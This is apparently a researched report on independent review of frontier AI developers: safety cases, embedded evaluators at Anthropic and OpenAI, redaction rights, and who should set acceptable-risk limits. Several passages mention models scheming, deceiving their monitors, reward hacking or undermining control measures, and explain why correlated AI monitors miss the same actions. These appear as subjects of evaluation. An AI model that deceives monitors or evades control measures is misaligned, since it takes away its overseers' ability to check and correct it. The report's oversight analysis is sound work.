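Another option is for the reviewer to write the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from AI companies' internal use of their models, and the companies had no right to approve it. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed publication of METR's 2026 reviews. The developer's framing matters less when the reviewer writes the report, but the reviewer still depends on the companies for much of its information. METR says the pilot behind the *Frontier Risk Report* "was not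 designed to provide robust accountability".

Clymer and others suggest that AI reviewers consider "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Against this, Feakins and colleagues cite the Ministry of Defence's rejection of risk cases, which Haddon-Cave had proposed. But they also point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. This suggests that the two proposals have little in common beyond the name, since Clymer's group wanted a second document for reviewers to set against the safety case, much like a counter-case. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether a second document would help.

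### Evidence gathered during development

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases done badly. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. The team should identify hazards, remove those it can, reduce the others, and record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

They give the example of a model that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The developer can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds another safeguard. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as the model flattering its users more. The safety argument draws on all of these steps, and a reviewer can check the record of each one.

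The review of DeepMind's safety case supports part of this reply. Such a process would have produced several of the missing documents, including the hazard log. Feakins and colleagues also criticise an earlier template for AI safety cases for attaching evidence to a claim without explaining why the evidence supported it, and the reviewers found the same fault in DeepMind's safety case.

However, the reply doesn't fully answer Greenblatt's worry about motivated reasoning. People who record hazards during development may still want to conclude that those hazards are under control. BAE's engineers listed the hazard that destroyed the Nimrod but left it unassessed. Feakins and colleagues likewise start their example argument from the goal that the system does not lead to a catastrophe, and then gather support for it.

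An experiment could help to show whether arguing that a model is unsafe reveals hazards that a safety case misses. Two teams would receive the same development records, and one would write a safety case while the other wrote a counter-case, arguing that the model was unsafe. If both found nearly the same hazards, that would suggest that a good development process brings most hazards to light, whichever side a team argues. If the second team found serious hazards that the first had missed, developers would have a strong reason to commission a counter-case as well.

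## How independent are the evaluators now working inside AI companies?

Six METR researchers now work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees, and they can publish without the company's approval. That makes them more independent than any of the four groups OpenAI has agreed to let in, although OpenAI's chief executive had promised the same kind of access. But Anthropic itself chose METR, and it removed from a November 2026 METR report most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

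### Why evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, often with only 10 to 14 days' notice, according to a researcher quoted by NPR. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that some of the worst risks come from a company's own use of a model before release. Those risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

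In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

These promises went well beyond the usual terms. METR (2026) disclosed that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's Claude Opus 5.5 assessment, but that METR approved the final text.

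### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator at the top level.

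Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication, but it can ask METR to remove limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

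The right to look at safety practices matters because testing a model can show that it lies, but not that the company skipped a test its own safety framework required. To find that out, an evaluator needs to see how the company reached its decisions.

Anthropic chose its evaluator, METR, and the arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic compared it to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks, but the comparison is too generous because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

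### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September, before it named METR. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly. It said the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better system, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC (2026) reports.

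Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Part of its purpose is to get more companies to use Anthropic's tools. When NPR asked Accenture about the potential conflict of interest, the firm pointed to press releases that did not address it.

The arrangement also fits poorly with Anthropic's own standards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The people who run the joint business would have a reason to prefer a mild report, though "depend" may be too strong, since a firm of Accenture's size would survive losing Anthropic as a client.

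Evaluators had already objected to ties like this in an open letter, also in September, that set out minimum conditions for their work. They wrote that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and should have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Accenture would not meet the condition on other business even if a common fund paid for its evaluation.

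Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence was critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. It is less clear how much Faculty will be free to publish. Anthropic said it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, while they learn how its models operate.

### The first report from inside Anthropic

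METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Whether AI is speeding up research was probably an unusually hard subject to be open about. The best evidence might be a description of how researchers use AI, and competitors could copy those methods. A report on whether a model deceives its users might lose much less if sensitive details were withheld.

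METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they still can't check its reasoning. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. A second opinion would therefore be especially useful, but outside reviewers would have to give one without seeing most of the best evidence.

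Anthropic's redaction rights were also wider than the October announcement suggested. For this report, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR may have started the assessment under older terms, or the categories in the announcement may have been only examples. Either way, we learn little from a promise of "limited redactions" until we see how much a company removes.

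The report seems to have had an effect despite the redactions. Boise State Public Radio says a recent report, presumably METR's, on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

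Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will also study whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

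To answer these questions, Apollo will get relevant code, training data, records of reinforcement learning runs and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect trade secrets, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how any redactions affected its conclusions.

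The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides whom to authorise. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. According to terms that thezvi quotes, they cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

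**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which will examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

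Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI starting in early December. It will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning.

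Transluce will also see safety case documentation, so it may be able to tell whether the tests support the claims OpenAI bases on them. It can ask for more access, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report.

However, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outside evidence is scarcest for these models, and if Apollo is right, some of the worst risks arise at this stage. The committee could act on Transluce's findings, but the public would not know whether those findings justified action.

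**Goodfire** works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make training safer, but it is closer to helping OpenAI than to reviewing OpenAI's safety argument.

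### The arrangements compared

| Evaluator | Who selected it | Who pays | Access | Choice of questions | Right to publish | Can it check whether the company keeps its commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Mostly METR | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | Yes, its remit includes safety practices |
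| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | "Employee-like", with details unsettled in October | Safeguards and alignment | Probably needs approval at first | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed models, periods and staff | Four agreed questions | Two reports, after redaction | Not part of the task |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Records and model versions from one training run | METR, within that run | After redaction | Not part of the task |
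| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves its staff | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Some models, tests and safety case documents | OpenAI's alignment tests | After redaction, and only on released models | Not part of the task |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Internals of models in training | Monitoring and debugging | Some findings | Not part of the task |

Each company chose all of its own evaluators. The biggest differences are in access and in the last column. METR appears twice with very different powers, though its rule against taking fees is the same in both cases. We therefore can't infer much about how independent a particular assessment will be from who the evaluator is.

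### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four groups can read the company's Slack messages.

These limits make unexpected problems harder to find. Von Arx said of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." Suppose an engineer wrote in a Slack channel that a monitor had been switched off for a week. An assessor who could search the channel might find the message, but one who could only interview approved staff would have to think to ask about the monitor, and ask someone who knew.

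OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

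The plans for a second phase give some support to OpenAI's account. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. This could provide some of the missing evidence on whether safety arguments change decisions at OpenAI. But the two organisations have not finalised the details, and Altman did not describe employee-like access as something to work towards.

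thezvi welcomes the pilots as a first step but says they don't meet Altman's commitment. It notes that OpenAI's announcement linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, without mentioning his earlier and stronger pledge.

It also points out that none of the four groups is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This seems a more serious gap than the lack of access to Slack. Apollo might discover that a model had learned to deceive its monitors, but its four questions would not lead it to check whether the training team had answered the written dissent that OpenAI's guidelines require.

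### Trade secrets and the right to publish

According to two people who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking, as of 5 October, strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, because evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

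By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed, and a week later Anthropic announced METR's terms. Evaluators may have won better terms by resisting, or Anthropic may always have planned to treat METR more generously than newcomers.

The companies have good reasons for caution. An evaluator who learns why one company's training run succeeded could be very useful to another. The companies have discussed having staff observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Some information could also help people misuse a model. Anthropic says it shares such material privately so that evaluators can publish their conclusions and reasoning without publishing all of it.

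These precautions also make reviews worse. An employee may be less frank about a manager's decision with a colleague watching, and a rule against working at two companies would reduce an already small supply of evaluators. The evidence needed to judge a risk is often the information a company wants to protect. If a new training method makes a model both more capable and more deceptive, an evaluator can hardly explain the deception without describing the method. OpenAI's promise not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable doesn't settle such a case, because OpenAI would also have a legitimate reason to redact it.

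The report on the Hugging Face attack shows how the need for access can influence even an evaluator that takes no money. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

The two groups changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted some non-public information. The groups stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected their judgement while drafting, editing and redacting.

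The disclosure was unusually candid, and it doesn't mean the report was wrong. The worry was only partly self-interested, because the public learns less about future incidents if companies stop inviting evaluators. But the same worry gives every evaluator a reason to soften a report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the technology company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

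### The dismissals at OpenAI

Talking to outside evaluators looked riskier for OpenAI's staff after the company dismissed three safety researchers in October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, said publicly that they believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

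OpenAI, which had blamed breaches of its rules about sensitive information, disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors. The agreements it announced the following month show that it did not abandon the plan, but the researchers may still have been right about its terms. In a post that thezvi quotes, Balesni said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

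Both sides could be partly right, because an employee might share safety-relevant information with an evaluator in good faith and still break a confidentiality rule. That is less likely if the company tells staff clearly what they can share. An Anthropic employee who has been told to treat METR like a colleague has a fairly simple rule. An OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved has to consider whether they can talk to Apollo at all, and has recently seen three colleagues dismissed over sensitive information.

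### A small sector facing very large companies

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August, it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 70 times what METR raised in those six months. Goodfire turned it down.

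A shortage of staff may limit this work more than a shortage of money. METR's six researchers at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of its workforce, and it is also starting work at OpenAI. Placing six people in each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 people, more than 70% of METR's staff. Donations can grow fivefold in a year, but people who understand how frontier models are trained are scarce, and many of them work for the companies that need reviewing.

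More funding could also make evaluators less independent if it came from large AI companies. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who expects an "influx of capital", told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to rely on these companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

The shortage gives the best-known evaluators some bargaining power. If METR left Anthropic and said publicly that it had been unable to do its job, Anthropic would struggle to find a replacement that people trusted as much. New firms have no such reputation to bargain with, and they are the ones whose reports Anthropic reserves the right to approve.

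## Who should decide what counts as safe enough?

An elected government should decide how much harm is tolerable, and a technical body that AI companies don't fund should turn that decision into tests. Developers now mostly do both jobs for their own models. A developer can leave out a danger, use a vague term or choose a limit that its model already meets, and an honest reviewer may still approve the safety case. Several outside bodies could take over, but AI companies would fund or shape most of them, and nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model the way engineers measure the risk from an aircraft.

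### How an objective can settle the verdict

The simplest way to ensure in advance that a safety case succeeds is to leave a danger out of it. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that this omits combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned. The framework also omits two dangers that DeepMind's researchers had warned about elsewhere: mistakes by a model and harm from many AI systems interacting. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case was meant to cover mistakes. If it wasn't, an unreliable model could cause a disaster without contradicting anything in the case.

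In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause "severe harm" but did not define the term. In other work, DeepMind had described it as harm significant to humanity as a whole, and had written that whether a given harm is severe "is the purview of society". A company has no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable, but society has not decided either, so the reviewers had nothing to check the claim against. They wrote their own definition, under which harm is severe if a single incident causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

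That definition also involves choices that affect the verdict. If a model gave a million people bad financial advice that cost them $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion but might not count as a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would be severe under the reviewers' definition but would fall below the 1,000-death threshold of the objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

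A developer can also define everything clearly but set the limit where its model already passes. In its 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI said it would accept a model for release if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4. This doesn't prove that xAI chose the limit to suit the model, but a reviewer who confirmed the 43% would have learned very little about whether Grok 4 was safe.

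In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to let an AI agent manage software for banks. The developer and the reviewer agree on all the evidence, including how likely the agent is to cause a loss of any given size within a year. They still need to know only which losses count as severe and how likely a severe loss is allowed to be.

| "Severe" means a loss above | Estimated chance per year | If the limit is 0.1% per year | If the limit is 0.01% per year |
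|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2% | Fails | Fails |
| $400 million | 0.8% | Fails | Fails |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | Passes | Fails |
| $10 billion | 0.005% | Passes | Passes |

With a limit of 0.1%, the agent passes comfortably if "severe" means a loss of $1 billion, but it is eight times over the limit if "severe" means $400 million. Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million would count as severe only under the lower figure. More testing cannot settle which figure is right, because the two sides already agree about what the agent is likely to do.

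### How developers set and change their limits

Most developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, not for the probability of harm. Testing whether a model has such a capability is easier than estimating the chance of a disaster, but it doesn't show how much risk remains after safeguards are in place or whether that risk is acceptable.

DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, low enough that a model should reach them before it becomes dangerous. If a model stays below them, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers objected that developers are trying to improve many of the abilities these thresholds measure. For example, a model that understands its own situation is a better assistant, but it may also be better at scheming. The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level therefore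 has to be larger than the improvement between tests, which is hard to predict.

Developers can also change their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, and the company describes it as a "living document". Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The policy's third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under this version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

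Anthropic argues that the risks to society depend on what many developers do. If one careful company stops and the rest continue, the world may get equally dangerous models from less careful companies. This is a serious argument about the race as a whole, but it is weaker for a particular model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds danger even if a rival has already built the first. The argument also implies that a safety case for the same model could fail in March and pass in June because a competitor had caught up.

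Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge, when it delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks. But without the pledge, outsiders had less to hold the company to. In an older post on third-party testing, Anthropic called testing under its own policy "insufficient" because that testing relied on decisions by single private companies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that withholding a capability protects people less once it is available elsewhere.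 In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, so the provision may change or disappear.

These conditions would prevent OpenAI from quietly weakening its safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. They also allow safeguards to weaken gradually across the industry. Suppose four companies each promise to keep their safeguards slightly stronger than those of a fifth, the least careful. If the fifth relaxes its safeguards, the other four can relax theirs without breaking their promises.

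The Trump administration's accord with AI companies also appears to let the companies set the objective. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. They could use that time to press for strong ones, but the published milestones don't require the companies to take their advice.

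### Risk limits in nuclear power and aviation

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes numerical targets for the sites it licenses. Most have two levels. Risks above the upper level are normally too high for a new facility, and inspectors need not press for further improvements when risks are below the lower level. For an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people, the upper level is one in 100,000 per year and the lower level is one in ten million.

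A nuclear operator that meets the upper level must still, under British law, reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). Since a 1949 court ruling about a coal mine, this has meant that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a new valve costs £1 million and would prevent harm worth £800,000. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably have to fit it, because £1 million is not grossly more than £800,000.

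This duty reduces what a company gains by setting a lenient limit. An AI developer under the same duty would have to explain why it had left out an affordable safeguard, even if its model met every threshold. The developer and its regulator could often discuss that omission without agreeing on the total risk. But the duty relies on somebody outside the company to judge what is practicable. A developer racing its competitors might sincerely regard a month's delay as grossly disproportionate to the safety gained, and a regulator with no engineers of its own would struggle to challenge that judgment.

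Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States use a stricter number. An aircraft's maker must show that any failure that would cause a catastrophe is "extremely improbable", which the regulators' guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore set a limit for new designs of one such system-caused accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them.

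Regulators calculated the aviation limit from decades of crashes, but they also made a judgement when they chose to require that new aircraft be no worse than the existing record. They could do this because passengers already accepted that record by flying. Nobody has a comparable record for models that can hack into companies or help design a virus, and we shouldn't want to build one up through disasters.

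### Why AI numbers are harder to state and check

A flight hour is a natural unit for measuring an airliner's risk, but it isn't clear what the unit should be for an AI model. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a limit of one catastrophic action per billion requests allows about one catastrophe a day. A yearly limit avoids this problem, but whether the model meets it depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for, which the developer may not know before release.

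The chance of harm from an AI model, unlike the chance that a metal part will break under load, also depends on people who are trying to cause harm. Thousands of users may look for a way around the model's safeguards and share whatever works, so the risk can jump overnight even if the model hasn't changed.

Testing alone can't establish a very small probability. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would need about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 340,000 years. An AI developer could shorten this by running a million copies of a model at once for about four months. But the result would apply to real use only if the test conditions resembled real use and the model behaved the same way in both.

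Aircraft makers also supplement testing with data on how often individual parts fail, and they fit independent backups. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and no single event can disable both, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion.

AI developers can't safely multiply the failure probabilities of their safeguards, because their backups are often similar models. Two AI monitors that each miss one in 1,000 dangerous actions would both miss only one in a million if their errors were independent. But if they learned from similar data, and the second therefore misses a tenth of the actions that the first misses, both will miss one in 10,000. Aviation has a related difficulty with ordinary software, and its standards mostly require more rigorous development for more critical software rather than setting a maximum failure rate.

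Three researchers, two of whom held senior AI posts in the US government, conclude in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing frontier AI. Models reach the top scores on benchmarks, testers don't report how uncertain their results are, and certificates soon go out of date because the systems keep changing.

A number can be useful even if nobody can verify it exactly, because the developer has to say whether it is aiming for one in a thousand or one in ten million. Reviewers can often tell that the evidence falls far short of the second. The danger is false precision. A developer could reach one in ten million by multiplying six guesses, and a decision-maker might trust the result more than any of the guesses.

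### Who could set the objective?

The EU already has a code for general-purpose AI. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that AI companies would mostly fund. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned one of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a regulator that can block releases, and Australia's government plans to set standards by law. Developers could gain enough influence over any of these bodies to get the standard they prefer.

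| Candidate | Who would set the standard | Who would pay | How developers could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts wrote the Code, but each developer writes its own acceptance criteria | The public, for the Code and its enforcement | By choosing lenient criteria |
| Hassabis's standards body | A board with an independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members | Mostly AI companies | By threatening its funding or gradually winning over the board |
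| SAFA | Leaders not yet chosen, with three companies drawing up the plan | Probably AI companies | By choosing its leaders and deciding which models it covers |
| Amodei's regulator | Officials, with tests by an agency or by approved private evaluators | Unclear | Through dependent evaluators or political favours |
| An elected government | Legislators and ministers, advised by a regulator | Probably taxpayers | By lobbying, and by being the main source of expertise |

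### The EU Code

The European Commission published its Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants, including AI developers, commented. A developer that signs must define risk tiers and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must also allow a safety margin and must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

But the Code leaves the developer to decide how much risk that is. A framework document that METR (2025) posted has much the same wording, with commitments to define tiers for each systemic risk and to share "how we determine whether the risk is acceptable". Two developers could both follow this wording and set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

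The Code should help with undefined terms, because a developer must write down its criteria and justify them to the EU's AI Office. It helps less with limits that a model already meets. The EU can fine a developer for breaking the underlying law, but an official who thinks a limit is too lenient has no agreed number to compare it with.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. The new body would choose benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before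 release in the United States.

In his essay, Hassabis promises a board that "includes" independent experts and open-source representatives, which could mean two seats out of 20. He went further when speaking to a reporter. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a board with an independent majority. Hassabis published the plan in his own name but later called it "our proposal", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), so it seems fair to treat it as Google's position too.

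The developers would also help write the first tests, so they would have a good idea of what their models had to do. Hassabis recognises that they could then train their models to pass, and he wants the body eventually to build tests that developers have not seen.

FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it may be inclined to find problems, but the difference between 13 and none is large. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

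FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by having more public than industry governors. The writers for the Council on Foreign Relations warn that this may not last, because the public governors can develop conflicts of interest. They propose that only money from outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. This seems better than putting all the money in one fund, because a company that cut its contribution would delay some tests but could not soften the standard. The writers also think the public would distrust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies feared.

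### SAFA

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

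The companies originally wanted the federal government involved. The Information reported that a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that reports on the plan do not describe any enforcement powers. Without federal oversight, SAFA would lack the part of the FINRA model meant to correct a lenient regulator.

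The working group discussed several well-known people as possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden on science. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, although the group had not approached everyone on it. Barnes would bring expertise, but if SAFA certifies auditors, she would be advising on the rules for her own organisation and its competitors.

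SAFA could also be too strict with other companies. 李 reports that SAFA would decide which models need assessment, and that some in the industry fear it will shut out competitors, especially open-source developers. A rule that required a month of testing by a certified auditor would cost Google very little and might ruin a company with 30 employees. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, raised a similar concern when Amodei asked for a limited exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety standards. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

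Zuckerberg rejects shared standards and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. That would avoid a cartel, but each company would still choose its own objective.

### A regulator that can block a release

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes compulsory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his plan, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the main difference from Hassabis's plan is that Amodei's agency would have this power from the first day.

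A regulator with this power would still need an objective. Under the legislative proposal that Anthropic published with the essay, developers would write their own safety frameworks and state the standards they relied on. Someone in government would have to define "unacceptable", or the developers' frameworks would define it by default. OpenAI's proposal also leaves this question open, and its enforcement is weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it leaves the definition of thresholds largely to policymakers, and that its evaluators could not block a release.

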